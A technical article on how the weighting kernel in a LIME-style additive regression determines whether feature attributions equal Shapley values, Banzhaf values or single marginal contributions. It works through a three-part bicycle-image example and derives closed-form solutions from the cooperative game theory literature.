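# How the weighting kernel in a LIME-style additive fit yields Shapley values, Banzhaf values or single marginal contributions

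## The game, the additive model and the LIME fit

Feature attribution explains a model's prediction by scoring each part of the input for its influence on the output. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is one of the most widely used methods. It switches parts of the input on and off, records the output each time, and fits a weighted linear model to the records, so it needs no access to the model's internals. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores, and their meaning depends on how the records are weighted. Some weights yield Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a joint payoff in cooperative game theory, and others yield Banzhaf values, which come from the study of voting power. With still other weights, a coefficient measures only the change in output when one part is removed from the full input or added to an empty one.

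Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME to help people judge whether to trust a prediction. One of their examples was a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's scores showed that the classifier relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, presented KernelSHAP, which keeps LIME's regression but changes the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers citing LIME by January 2025.

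### From a prediction to a game

A cooperative game consists of a set D of d players and a function u that assigns a number u(S) to every subset S of D. Each subset is called a coalition. For example, the players might be employees, and u(S) the profit that the employees in S make without the others. In LIME, the players are parts of a single input. For an image they are usually superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), for a text they are words, and for a row of a table they are features such as age or income. The number u(S) is the model's output when only the parts in S stay in place. There are 2^d coalitions, so an image cut into thirty superpixels yields a game with more than a billion values.

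For a classifier, the output is normally the probability of one class, and each class has its own game. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing* that the same construction works for the class's log-odds, the model's loss, or any other quantity one can compute while withholding parts of the input. The choice matters because effects that are additive in log-odds generally aren't additive in probabilities.

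Most models cannot accept an input with missing parts, so something has to replace them. Ribeiro and colleagues grey out the missing superpixels of an image. For text, common practice is to delete the word or put a placeholder in its position. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists the three most popular approaches: insert a fixed reference value (a baseline), average the output over the feature's overall distribution in the data, or average it over the feature's distribution given the parts that remain. None of these removes a feature perfectly. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that a standard image classifier, given several common baselines with no photograph, assigned some of them to a class with high confidence. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a model correctly labels "tumor" until black patches cover irrelevant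 regions. The label then changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. For tables, LIME draws the replacement from values other than the original, so the replacement still depends on the value it is meant to hide. Covert and colleagues argue that this does not fully remove the feature. A game therefore describes a model together with a replacement rule, and no choice of weights in the later regression can correct for a bad rule.

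### A three-player example

A small invented game is enough to illustrate all the scores. Suppose a photograph of a bicycle has three superpixels: the wheels (player 1), the frame (player 2) and the saddle (player 3). Let u(S) be the classifier's score for "bicycle" when only the parts in S are visible, minus its score for a completely grey image.

| Visible parts | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
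|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 24 |

The subtraction makes u(∅) equal to 0, where ∅ is the empty coalition. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) notes that most work on cooperative games assumes this. A real model usually returns a nonzero value for a blank input, so the formulas below keep u(∅). Subtracting a constant from every value of u changes none of the four scores, because they depend only on differences between values of u.

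The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not contain i is u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S), the change in u when i joins S. Each player in this game has four marginal contributions, one for each coalition of the other two players, including the empty coalition.

| Player | Joining nobody | Joining one other player | Joining both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wheels) | 4 | 10 with player 2, 4 with player 3 | 22 |
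| 2 (frame) | 2 | 8 with player 1, 2 with player 3 | 20 |
| 3 (saddle) | 0 | 0 with player 1, 0 with player 2 | 12 |

The wheels add 4 points when the rest of the image is grey and 22 points when the frame and saddle are visible. The saddle adds nothing unless both other parts are visible. A score has to reduce a player's row of the table to one number, and the four scores below do this in different ways.

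### Four scores from the same numbers

The removal contribution starts from the full input and takes away one player:

u(D) − u(D∖{i})

Here D∖{i} is the set of all players except i. The score is also called leave-one-out or occlusion, the latter after a technique that blanks out one region of an image at a time. In the example it is 24 − 2 = 22 for the wheels, 24 − 4 = 20 for the frame and 24 − 12 = 12 for the saddle. Computing the scores for all players takes only d + 1 values of u. But the scores can be misleading when features duplicate one another. If either of two features is sufficient for a prediction, removing only one barely changes the prediction, so both score close to zero even though the prediction depends on the pair.

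The inclusion contribution begins at the other end, with nothing in place:

u({i}) − u(∅)

This gives 4 for the wheels, 2 for the frame and 0 for the saddle. It takes just as little computation, but it leaves out everything that players contribute only in combination with others. The saddle scores 0, although it adds 12 points when it joins the wheels and frame.

The Banzhaf value uses all of a player's marginal contributions and averages them with equal weight:

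(1 / 2^(d−1)) × Σ (u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)), summed over every coalition S without i

With three players there are 2² = 4 such coalitions, so the wheels get (4 + 10 + 4 + 22) / 4 = 10, the frame gets (2 + 8 + 2 + 20) / 4 = 8 and the saddle gets (0 + 0 + 0 + 12) / 4 = 3. The same value is also the mean of u over the coalitions that contain i, minus the mean over those that do not. Covert and colleagues consider this reading more useful for explaining models. For the wheels the two means are (4 + 12 + 4 + 24) / 4 = 11 and (0 + 2 + 0 + 2) / 4 = 1, and the difference is again 10.

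The Shapley value averages over orders instead of coalitions. Imagine that the players join one at a time, and credit each with the change in u at the moment of joining. The Shapley value is a player's average credit over all d! possible orders. With three players there are six:

| Order of joining | Credit to 1 | Credit to 2 | Credit to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
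| 2, 1, 3 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 11 | 9 | 4 |

Listing the orders quickly becomes impractical, but many of them lead to the same marginal contribution. Player i joins exactly the coalition S in |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! of the orders, where |S| is the number of players in S: the members of S can arrive in any order before i, and the remaining players in any order after. Dividing by the total number of orders gives the usual formula:

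Σ (|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!) × (u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)), summed over every coalition S without i

For three players, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when S contains both other players. The wheels get 4/3 + 10/6 + 4/6 + 22/3 = 11, as in the table.

Voting theory has long distinguished between counting coalitions and counting orders. In *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, Dubey and Shapley (1979) describe the Banzhaf index as depending on the number of ways a voter can swing the outcome, whereas the Shapley–Shubik index depends on the number of orders of support in which the voter is pivotal. They call the two indices comparable but not equivalent. The results also differ in the example, where the Banzhaf values are 10, 8 and 3 and the Shapley values are 11, 9 and 4.

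All four scores are semivalues, which average a player's marginal contributions using weights that depend only on the size of the coalition the player joins. They differ in the total weight they give to all the coalitions of each size. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) writes the Shapley value as the semivalue that gives every size the same total weight. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, so sizes with more coalitions receive a larger total. Inclusion puts all its weight on the smallest size, and removal puts all its weight on the largest.

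| Score | Total weight on joining 0, 1 or 2 others | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 21 |
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 11 | 9 | 4 | 24 |
| Removal | 0, 0, 1 | 22 | 20 | 12 | 54 |

The wheels rank first and the saddle last under all four, but the values differ widely. The saddle's share of the total ranges from zero under inclusion to more than a fifth under removal.

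### Efficiency and the dummy property

The last column of the table relates to efficiency. A score is efficient if its values for the players always add up to u(D) − u(∅), the difference between the full input and the empty one. In the bicycle game that difference is 24, and only the Shapley values sum to it. *A Note on Multinomial Probabilistic Values* states that the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue, so other semivalues may sum to the difference in a particular game, but none does so in every game.

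Efficiency lets a reader treat the scores as shares of the prediction. Without it, a removal score of 22 still correctly measures the effect of removing the wheels, but it doesn't mean that the wheels account for 22 of the 24 points and everything else for the remaining 2. Lundberg and Lee consider the corresponding requirement on an explanation, which they call local accuracy, essential. Covert and colleagues also favour the Shapley value, though they concede that the best property may depend on the use.

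The dummy property is easier to meet. It requires a score of zero for any player that never changes u by joining a coalition. All four scores satisfy it because they average marginal contributions, which are all zero for such a player. However, a player with a score of zero isn't necessarily a dummy. The saddle's inclusion score is zero, but adding the saddle to a coalition can raise u from 12 to 24.

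One of the axioms that Lloyd Shapley used to define his value implies both efficiency and the dummy property. In the version given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, if players outside a set T never make a difference to u, the scores of the players in T must add up to u(T). Taking T to be all the players gives efficiency (with u(∅) equal to 0). If one player is a dummy, the set of all players and the set without the dummy both qualify as T and have the same value, so the dummy's score must be zero.

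### The regression

LIME computes none of these averages directly. It approximates the game with an additive model, which consists of an intercept b_0 and one fixed coefficient b_i for each player. The model's estimate of u(S) is b_0 plus the coefficients of the players in S. Covert and colleagues write the fit as a search for the numbers b_0, b_1, …, b_d that make the following expression as small as possible:

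Σ π(S) × (b_0 + Σ b_i − u(S))² + Ω(b_1, …, b_d)

The outer sum runs over every coalition S ⊆ D and the inner sum over the players i in S. The explanation is the set of fitted values b_1 to b_d. In practice, LIME evaluates the model on a random sample of coalitions, and the full sum describes the limit of infinitely many samples.

The squared term is the additive model's error on one coalition, and the weighting kernel π(S) sets how much that error counts. Ribeiro and colleagues meant the kernel to measure proximity to the original input. An input that keeps most of its parts resembles the original, so its error should count for more, and they chose a kernel that decays exponentially with distance from the full input. The penalty Ω is there to keep the additive model readable. The original Ω limits how many parts may have non-zero coefficients, because a person learns little from a linear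 model with hundreds of them.

The kernel π matters because the bicycle game u is not additive. In an additive model, a player's marginal contribution is its coefficient b_i whatever coalition it joins, but the wheels' marginal contributions are 4, 10, 4 and 22. Any value of their coefficient b_1 therefore leaves the model wrong on some coalitions, and π determines which coefficients fit best by setting how much each coalition's error counts. If u were additive and the fit had no penalty, every kernel with positive weight on all coalitions would give the same coefficients, and they would fit u exactly.

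Lundberg and Lee observed that LIME's kernel and penalty were heuristic choices and that the resulting coefficients are not Shapley values. They gave a kernel that does produce Shapley values when the penalty is removed. Covert and colleagues proved that, with Ω set to zero, suitable kernels make the coefficients equal to any of the four scores. For the bicycle game, the same least-squares problem can therefore return (11, 9, 4), (10, 8, 3), (22, 20, 12) or (4, 2, 0), depending on the kernel. Yet its formula contains no marginal contributions or orders of joining, only the values u(S) and a weight for each.

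## How the weights on each coalition size determine the coefficients

The LIME fit has an explicit solution when its kernel is size-only, meaning that every coalition with s players has the same weight π(s). Without the penalty Ω, the solution splits into the differences between the coefficients and their sum. The differences depend on the weights for sizes 1 to d − 1, while the sum depends on the weights for all sizes, including the empty and full coalitions. The sum comes from a straight line fitted to d + 1 averages, one for each coalition size.

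### The conditions at the minimum

Let r(S) be the error on coalition S, that is, u(S) minus b_0 and minus the coefficients of the players in S. At the minimum, the derivative of the weighted sum of squares with respect to each unknown is zero. This gives d + 1 equations, which statisticians call the normal equations:

Σ π(|S|) × r(S) = 0, summed over every coalition S

Σ π(|S|) × r(S) = 0, summed over every coalition S that contains i

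The first equation comes from the intercept. The second holds for each player i separately.

### Differences between coefficients

Subtract player j's equation from player i's. Coalitions that contain both players appear in both equations and cancel. The remaining coalitions form pairs T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j}, where T contains neither player. The two members of a pair have the same size and therefore the same weight. Their errors differ by u(T ∪ {i}) − u(T ∪ {j}) − (b_i − b_j), because the intercept and the coefficients of the players in T cancel. Solving for the difference gives

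b_i − b_j = Σ π(|T|+1) × (u(T ∪ {i}) − u(T ∪ {j})) / Σ π(|T|+1)

with both sums over every coalition T that contains neither i nor j. The difference between two coefficients is thus a weighted average of the effect of putting i in j's place. The weights π(0) and π(d) do not appear, since the empty coalition contains neither player and the full coalition contains both.

In the bicycle game, the frame alone scores 2 points more than the saddle alone. The frame and wheels together score 12, while the saddle and wheels score 4, a difference of 8. So b_2 − b_3 equals (2π(1) + 8π(2)) / (π(1) + π(2)), which can lie anywhere from 2 to 8. It is 2 for the inclusion scores, 5 for the Banzhaf and Shapley values, and 8 for the removal scores. The wheels score 2 points more than the frame both alone and with the saddle, so b_1 − b_2 is 2 under every kernel that depends only on coalition size and for which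 the difference is defined.

### The sum of the coefficients

Now add up the equations of all d players. A coalition with s players appears in s of them, so the total is Σ |S| × π(|S|) × r(S) = 0. Let ū(s) be the average of u over the coalitions of size s, C(d, s) the number of such coalitions, and m the mean of the coefficients b_1 to b_d. Each player belongs to equally many coalitions of size s, so the additive model's average estimate at that size is b_0 + s × m. Grouping the coalitions by size leaves two equations:

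Σ C(d, s) π(s) × (ū(s) − b_0 − s × m) = 0

Σ s × C(d, s) π(s) × (ū(s) − b_0 − s × m) = 0

Both sums run over s from 0 to d. These are the normal equations for a weighted least-squares line fitted to the points (s, ū(s)), where point s has weight C(d, s) π(s). The line has intercept b_0 and slope m, and the coefficients sum to d × m.

The size averages of the bicycle game are 0, 2, 6 and 24. With equal weights on all coalitions, the four points have weights 1, 3, 3 and 1. The weighted mean size is 1.5. The weighted products of deviations add up to 42 and the weighted squared deviations in size to 6, so the slope is 7 and the coefficients sum to 21, as the Banzhaf values do. Other weights give other lines:

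| Weights π(0), π(1), π(2), π(3) | Line | Slope | Sum | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | best fit to all four points | 7 | 21 | 10, 8, 3 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | through the first two points | 2 | 6 | 4, 2, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | through the last two points | 18 | 54 | 22, 20, 12 |
| ∞, 1, 1, ∞ | through both end points | 8 | 24 | 11, 9, 4 |

The infinite weights in the last row represent the limit where the error on the empty and full coalitions shrinks to zero. In the third row, the removal scores sum to 54 even though the full coalition is worth only 24, because the line through the last two points has intercept −30. The additive model is therefore exact for the full photograph but estimates −30 for the grey image, whose true value is 0.

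Averaging the difference formula over all players j and adding the slope gives each coefficient directly:

b_i = m + (a_i − ā) / A

Here a_i is the sum of π(|S|) × u(S) over all coalitions S that contain i, except the full coalition D, and ā is the mean of a_1 to a_d. The divisor A is the sum of C(d−2, s−1) × π(s) over coalition sizes s from 1 to d − 1. With equal weights in the bicycle game, a_1, a_2 and a_3 are 20, 16 and 6, ā is 14 and A is 2. Subtracting ā from each a_i and dividing by A gives 3, 1 and −4, so the coefficients are 7 + 3 = 10, 7 + 1 = 8 and 7 − 4 = 3.

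With non-negative weights, the solution is unique if at least two sizes have positive weight and at least one of them lies strictly between 0 and d. A kernel that puts all its weight on one intermediate size still determines the differences between coefficients, but not the line, because infinitely many lines pass through one point.

### Least square values

Game theorists had solved almost the same problem decades before LIME. They wanted to divide u(D) among the players, so they required the scores to sum to u(D) and took u(∅) to be 0. They call the error on a coalition its excess, the amount by which u(S) exceeds what its members receive. A coalition with a large excess has reason to be dissatisfied. *The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games* (Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo, 1998) studies the divisions that minimise a weighted variance of the excesses, with weights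 that depend only on coalition size, and names them least square values. As restated in *Individual weighted excess and least square values* (Zhang, van den Brink and colleagues), the solution is the formula above with u(D)/d in place of the slope m. The sum constraint therefore changes every coefficient by the same amount.

Faigle and Grabisch (2019), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Game*, credit Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau with solving this least-squares problem in 1988 for positive weights that depend only on coalition size, and with obtaining the Shapley value as a special case. *The Least Square Values and the Shapley Value for Cooperative TU Games* traces the problem and its solution back to work by M. Keane in 1968.

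Zhang and colleagues define a player's weighted excess as the weighted sum of the excesses of all coalitions the player belongs to. They show that when the weights depend only on coalition size, the least square value makes this quantity equal for all players, which is the condition from the normal equations that produced the difference formula. Kobayashi (2021), in *A Characterization of the Shapley Value based on "Equal Excess"*, found that the Shapley value satisfies this condition in every game if and only if the weights are proportional to 1/C(d−2, s−1).

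Faigle and Grabisch mistakenly print the reciprocal of these Shapley weights. With four players, the printed formula gives sizes 1, 2 and 3 weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, while the correct ratio is 2 : 1 : 2. An earlier version of their paper, *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2018), contains the same error. In that version they also object that Ruiz and colleagues' claim of a unique solution fails for arbitrary weights. The objection is correct if weights may be negative or all zero. As Kobayashi presents the family, however, the weights on sizes 1 to d − 1 are non-negative and not all zero, so the divisor A is positive and the constrained solution is unique.

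Faigle and Grabisch's main theorem is much more general. Every score that is linear in u and returns the correct coefficients when u is already additive solves some least-squares problem with linear constraints, provided that the problem may weight errors in more complicated ways than one number per coalition. All semivalues qualify, so the useful question is whether a kernel with one weight per coalition is enough, rather than whether a least-squares problem exists.

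### A recipe for semivalues

For semivalues, the kernel follows from comparing differences. Let p_s be the weight that a semivalue gives to player i's marginal contribution to each coalition of size s, for s from 0 to d − 1. The table of four scores in the previous section instead gave the total weight for all coalitions of a size. Summed over all coalitions without i, the weights p_s add up to 1.

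To compare players i and j, take again a coalition T that contains neither, with t members. Player i's score includes two marginal contributions connected with T:

- i joins T, with weight p_t: u(T ∪ {i}) − u(T)
- i joins T ∪ {j}, with weight p_(t+1): u(T ∪ {i, j}) − u(T ∪ {j})

Player j's score includes the same two with i and j exchanged. In the difference between the scores, u(T) and u(T ∪ {i, j}) cancel, and what remains is (p_t + p_(t+1)) × (u(T ∪ {i}) − u(T ∪ {j})). The regression weights the same comparison by π(t+1). The two agree for every game if

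π(s) is proportional to p_(s−1) + p_s, for s from 1 to d − 1

The proportionality constant doesn't matter, because the difference formula divides by the total weight. Summed over all T, p_t + p_(t+1) equals 1, so the regression returns the semivalue's differences at the right scale.

For three players, the inclusion score has marginal weights 1, 0, 0, so the recipe puts all the intermediate weight on size 1. The removal score has weights 0, 0, 1, so all the intermediate weight is on size 2. The Banzhaf weights 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and the Shapley weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/3 both give 1/2 on each of the two sizes, which explains why the Shapley values 11, 9, 4 are exactly one point above the Banzhaf values 10, 8, 3. With four players, the Banzhaf value still requires equal weights on sizes 1, 2 and 3, but the Shapley value requires the ratio 2 : 1 : 2.

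Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, credit Ruiz and colleagues with the recipe for a fit under a sum constraint and extend it to a fit with a free intercept, as in LIME. They call the scores probabilistic values and reserve "semivalue" for a narrower class. They apply the recipe to datamodels, which are regressions that predict a trained model's output from the list of examples in its training set. The players are then training examples instead of parts of an input, but the least-squares problem is the same.

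### Fixing the common shift

The recipe gives coefficients equal to the semivalue plus a constant c, which is the same for all players but varies from game to game. This constant doesn't change how the players rank, but it matters when someone reads a single score, because a dummy player would get c instead of zero.

One remedy is to choose the weights of the empty and full coalitions, which affect only the sum. In the bicycle game with π(1) = π(2) = 1, they have this effect:

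| π(0) and π(3) | Coefficients | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 5, 0 | 12 |
| 1 | 10, 8, 3 | 21 |
| ∞ | 11, 9, 4 | 24 |

For the product kernel, the formula also gives the right weights for the empty and full coalitions. Li and Yu cite a 2011 result by Marichal and Mathonet that the kernel p^|S| (1−p)^(d−|S|) leaves no shift when it is applied to every coalition, including these two. Setting p = 1/2 gives all coalitions equal weight.

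Other semivalues have no suitable end weights. One example is the average of the inclusion and removal scores in a four-player game. Its sum over the players is 2 × (ū(1) − ū(0) + ū(4) − ū(3)), so ū(1) has a positive coefficient and ū(3) a negative one. The recipe gives positive weight to sizes 1 and 3. In the slope of a fitted line, averages at sizes above the weighted mean size have positive coefficients and those at sizes below it have negative ones. Size 1 would therefore have to be above the mean and size 3 below it, which is impossible for any end weights.

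For the Shapley value, the natural remedy is to constrain the sum of the scores, which is always u(D) − u(∅) and takes only two evaluations of the model to find. Imposing the same constraint for another semivalue returns that semivalue plus an equal correction for every player. The scores are then efficient, but a dummy generally gets a nonzero score. Recovering the semivalue itself requires knowing its sum, which usually depends on the average of u at every coalition size.

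An added null player solves the problem for every semivalue. Li and Yu (2024), in *Faster Approximation of Probabilistic and Distributional Values via Least Squares*, extend the game by a player 0 (numbered d + 1 in their paper) who never changes u. They fit the additive model to the larger game and subtract the null player's coefficient from all the others. The difference formula shows why this works. Compare player i with the null player, and let T be any coalition of the remaining players. Replacing the null player by i changes the value from u(T) to u(T ∪ {i}), which is i's marginal contribution to T. So b_i − b_0* (writing b_0* for the null player's coefficient, to keep it apart from the intercept) is a weighted average of marginal contributions. The weight on joining a coalition of t players is π(t+1). Setting

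π(s) = p_(s−1), for s from 1 to d

in the larger game therefore returns the semivalue exactly. The kernel is simply the list of marginal weights, moved up by one size.

The removal score is the easiest case to check because its only nonzero marginal weight is p_2 = 1. In the extended bicycle game, all the weight therefore falls on the four coalitions of size 3. The coalition of the wheels, frame and saddle has value 24. Replacing the wheels, the frame or the saddle with the null player gives 2, 4 or 12. Li and Yu's fit has no intercept and matches all four values exactly, with coefficients of 12 for the wheels, 10 for the frame, 2 for the saddle and −10 for the null player. Subtracting the null player's coefficient from the other three gives the removal scores, 22, 20 and 12.

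Li and Yu turned the device into a sampling method, the Generic Estimator based on Least Squares (GELS), which doesn't require solving a regression. As in the closed formula above, the difference between two coefficients depends only on the weighted totals a_i. GELS draws coalitions of the extended game at random, with probabilities proportional to the kernel, and keeps a running mean of u for each player over the coalitions that contain that player. It then subtracts the null player's mean from each of the others and multiplies the differences by a known constant. Each evaluation of u updates the mean of every player in the coalition, whereas sampling marginal contributions directly takes two evaluations to update one player. If only the ranking matters, the simpler GELS-R omits the null player and uses the weights p_(s−1) + p_s.

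### The FW-Shapley proposition

In *FW-Shapley*, Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian (2025) present a least-squares characterisation of weighted Shapley values and write that they know of no earlier one. These scores, also called Beta Shapley values, are semivalues with two parameters, α and β. They emphasise what a player adds to small coalitions when α is above 1 and β equals 1, and what it adds to large coalitions when β is above 1 and α equals 1. Setting both to 1 gives the ordinary Shapley value. The characterisation was developed to train a neural network that outputs the scores in one pass. Computing the correct scores for every training example would take too long, so training requires an objective that the correct scores minimise.

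Panda and colleagues' proposition fixes the intercept at u(∅) and minimises a weighted sum of squares. In terms of the marginal weights, its kernel is p_(s−1) / (d − s), up to a constant factor, whereas the recipe requires p_(s−1) + p_s. For these semivalues, the proposed kernel equals the required one multiplied by 1 + (α − 1)/(d − s), again up to a constant. When α is 1, this factor is 1 and the differences are exactly right for any number of players. Their proof uses a large-d approximation even in this case, although the differences don't need it.

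If α is above 1, the differences are only approximate. For α = 2 and β = 1, the scores in the bicycle game are 8, 6 and 2. The recipe weights sizes 1 and 2 in the ratio 2:1, which puts the frame 4 points ahead of the saddle. The proposed kernel weights them 3:2, which puts the frame 4.4 points ahead. The error shrinks in large games, which the proposition assumes. With α = 16, β = 1 and 1,024 players (the number of pixels in a CIFAR-10 image), the excess weight averages less than 2% over the comparisons that enter a difference.

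The common shift is a more serious problem, and a larger game does not remove it. Take α = 1 and β = 2, where the differences between scores are exact. The correct scores in the bicycle game are 14, 12 and 6, which sum to 32. The proposed kernel divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions. Treating those two weights as infinite, as for the Shapley value, forces the sum to 24 and gives about 11.3, 9.3 and 3.3. Leaving the two coalitions out gives about 6.2, 4.2 and −1.8, so the saddle gets a negative score even though it never lowers u. Panda and colleagues allow for a constraint on the sum, and their proof ends with the weighted Shapley formula plus a leftover term C/d, where C is the imposed sum. They do not show how to choose C so that the scores are correct.

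A finite weight on the full coalition can correct the fit in some cases. With α = 2 and β = 1, the fit returns exactly 8, 6 and 2 if the weights on coalition sizes 1, 2 and 3 are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 2 and the intercept is fixed at u(∅). The null player property holds for all values of α and β.

The claim of novelty is also wrong. The result that Li and Yu attribute to Ruiz and colleagues already gives the differences between scores for every semivalue, including these, and Li and Yu's null-player fit gives the scores themselves. Li and Yu had also trained networks on a related least-squares objective to value data points the networks had not seen. Panda and colleagues do cite the 1988 paper by Charnes and his co-authors, crediting it with the characterisation of the ordinary Shapley value, and their own proof starts from its general theorem.

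Their experiments could not have revealed the shift in feature attribution. They report that their network beats FastSHAP, a similar network trained for ordinary Shapley values, by an average of 27% on inclusion AUC, which measures how often the classifier is right as pixels are added to an image in order of estimated importance. Adding the same constant to every pixel's score does not change that order, so it does not change the inclusion AUC.

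## Equal weights yield Banzhaf values

If every coalition has the same weight, π(S) = 1, the fit is ordinary least squares over all 2^d coalitions, and its coefficients are the Banzhaf values. For the bicycle game, the formula for size-only kernels already gave these values as 10, 8 and 3. A more direct proof also shows why the coefficients of this fit stay the same under changes that would alter them with most other kernels.

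### The proof

Let x_i equal 1 when coalition S contains player i and 0 when it does not, so that the additive model reads b_0 + Σ b_i x_i. Now centre each indicator by subtracting ½. The result is +½ for coalitions that contain i and −½ for the rest, and the model becomes

c + Σ b_i (x_i − ½), with c = b_0 + ½ Σ b_i

Centring changes the constant but leaves b_1 to b_d as they were.

Half of all coalitions contain player i, so i's centred indicator sums to zero over the 2^d coalitions. The product of two different players' centred indicators also sums to zero, because it is +¼ in the half of the coalitions where both players are present or both absent, and −¼ in the other half. The columns of the regression are therefore uncorrelated. The square of a centred indicator is always ¼, so it sums to 2^d / 4.

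The normal equations require the errors to sum to zero, both as they stand and after multiplication by each centred indicator. Because the cross terms vanish, each equation contains a single unknown. The first gives c as the mean of u over all coalitions. The equation for player i gives

b_i = (4 / 2^d) × Σ (x_i − ½) × u(S), summed over every coalition S

This sum gives weight 1/2^(d−1) to each of the 2^(d−1) coalitions that contain i and weight −1/2^(d−1) to each of the 2^(d−1) coalitions that don't. So b_i is the mean of u over the coalitions with i minus the mean of u over the coalitions without i, which is the Banzhaf value.

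Hammer and Holzman (1992), in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*, reach the result without centring. In 0/1 coding, the errors at the minimum average zero over all coalitions and over those that contain i, so they also average zero over those without i. The model therefore has the same mean as u in both groups. Every other player is present in half of each group, so the model's two means differ by b_i, and so do u's.

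The intercept in the original 0/1 coding follows from c:

b_0 = (mean of u) − ½ Σ b_i

In the bicycle game, the mean is 48/8 = 6 and the coefficients sum to 21, so the intercept is 6 − 21/2 = −4.5.

| Visible parts | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| Additive model | −4.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 13.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 16.5 |

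The four coalitions with the wheels average 11 in both rows, and the four without them average 1. But the model's largest error is on the full photograph, which it estimates at 16.5 when the true value is 24. The full photograph is the input being explained, but equal weights count it no more than any other coalition. It is one of eight coalitions here, and would be one of more than a billion for an image with thirty superpixels. About 96% of those coalitions keep between 10 and 20 superpixels, so a Banzhaf value for such an image mostly measures what a part adds to a picture that is already about half grey.

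### Leaving out players or the intercept

Since each equation has only one unknown, a player's coefficient doesn't depend on which other players are in the model. If we fit just an intercept and the wheels to the bicycle game, the wheels' coefficient is still 10, but the intercept changes from −4.5 to 1.

With the removal kernel, by contrast, the wheels get 22 in the full model but only about 11.3 when the frame and saddle are dropped from the model. This kernel puts equal weight on the full photograph and the three coalitions with one part missing. The only coalition without the wheels contains both other parts, so the presence of the wheels is correlated with the presence of the others. The wheels' coefficient therefore absorbs part of the effect of the frame and saddle when they are dropped.

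Adding terms to the model keeps the single-player coefficients equal to the Banzhaf values only if the new terms are centred as well. Hammer and Holzman also fit models with an extra term x_i x_j for each pair of players. For the bicycle game, their formula gives the wheels, frame and saddle single-player coefficients of 1, −1 and −3, which estimate what each part adds when both others are absent. Writing the pair terms as (x_i − ½)(x_j − ½) restores the Banzhaf values of 10, 8 and 3, because the centred products are uncorrelated with the centred indicators.

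The coding also matters when the intercept is omitted. Without an intercept, a model in 0/1 coding has to estimate zero for the empty coalition, whereas the best model for the bicycle game estimates −4.5. The coefficients therefore fall to 7.75, 5.75 and 0.75. Comparing the normal equations with and without b_0 shows that omitting the intercept changes every coefficient by 2b_0/(d + 1), where b_0 is the intercept of the full fit, so here each changes by −2.25. The ranking stays the same, but adding a constant to u now changes the scores. Setting u(∅) to zero beforehand does not prevent the change in the coefficients, since the bicycle game already has u(∅) = 0.

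In centred coding, the constant column is uncorrelated with all the others, so omitting it leaves the coefficients at 10, 8 and 3. But the estimates become worse because each falls by the mean of u. The estimate for the full photograph, for example, drops from 16.5 to 10.5.

### The product kernel

Equal weights are, up to a constant factor, the p = ½ case of the product kernel p^|S| (1−p)^(d−|S|). Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, interpret a coalition's weight as the probability that it forms when players join independently. If each player joins with probability p, the proof above still works with x_i − p in place of x_i − ½, because the new columns have weighted mean zero, are uncorrelated by independence, and each have variance p(1−p).

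The coefficient b_i is then the expected value of u when i is present minus its expected value when i is absent. The other players join with the same probabilities in both cases, so the difference is an expected marginal contribution:

b_i = Σ p^|S| (1−p)^(d−1−|S|) × (u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)), summed over every coalition S without i

Marichal and Mathonet call this score the weighted Banzhaf power index. The intercept is the expected value of u minus p Σ b_i.

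In the bicycle game, the wheels join no other part with probability (1−p)², only the frame with probability p(1−p), only the saddle with probability p(1−p), and both with probability p². The wheels' coefficient is therefore 4(1−p)² + 14p(1−p) + 22p² = 4 + 6p + 12p². The frame's coefficient is 2 + 6p + 12p², and the saddle's is 12p².

| p | Wheels | Frame | Saddle | Intercept | Estimate for the full photograph |
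|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 4.72 | 2.72 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 7.48 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 3 | −4.5 | 16.5 |
| 0.9 | 19.12 | 17.12 | 9.72 | −22.36 | 23.60 |
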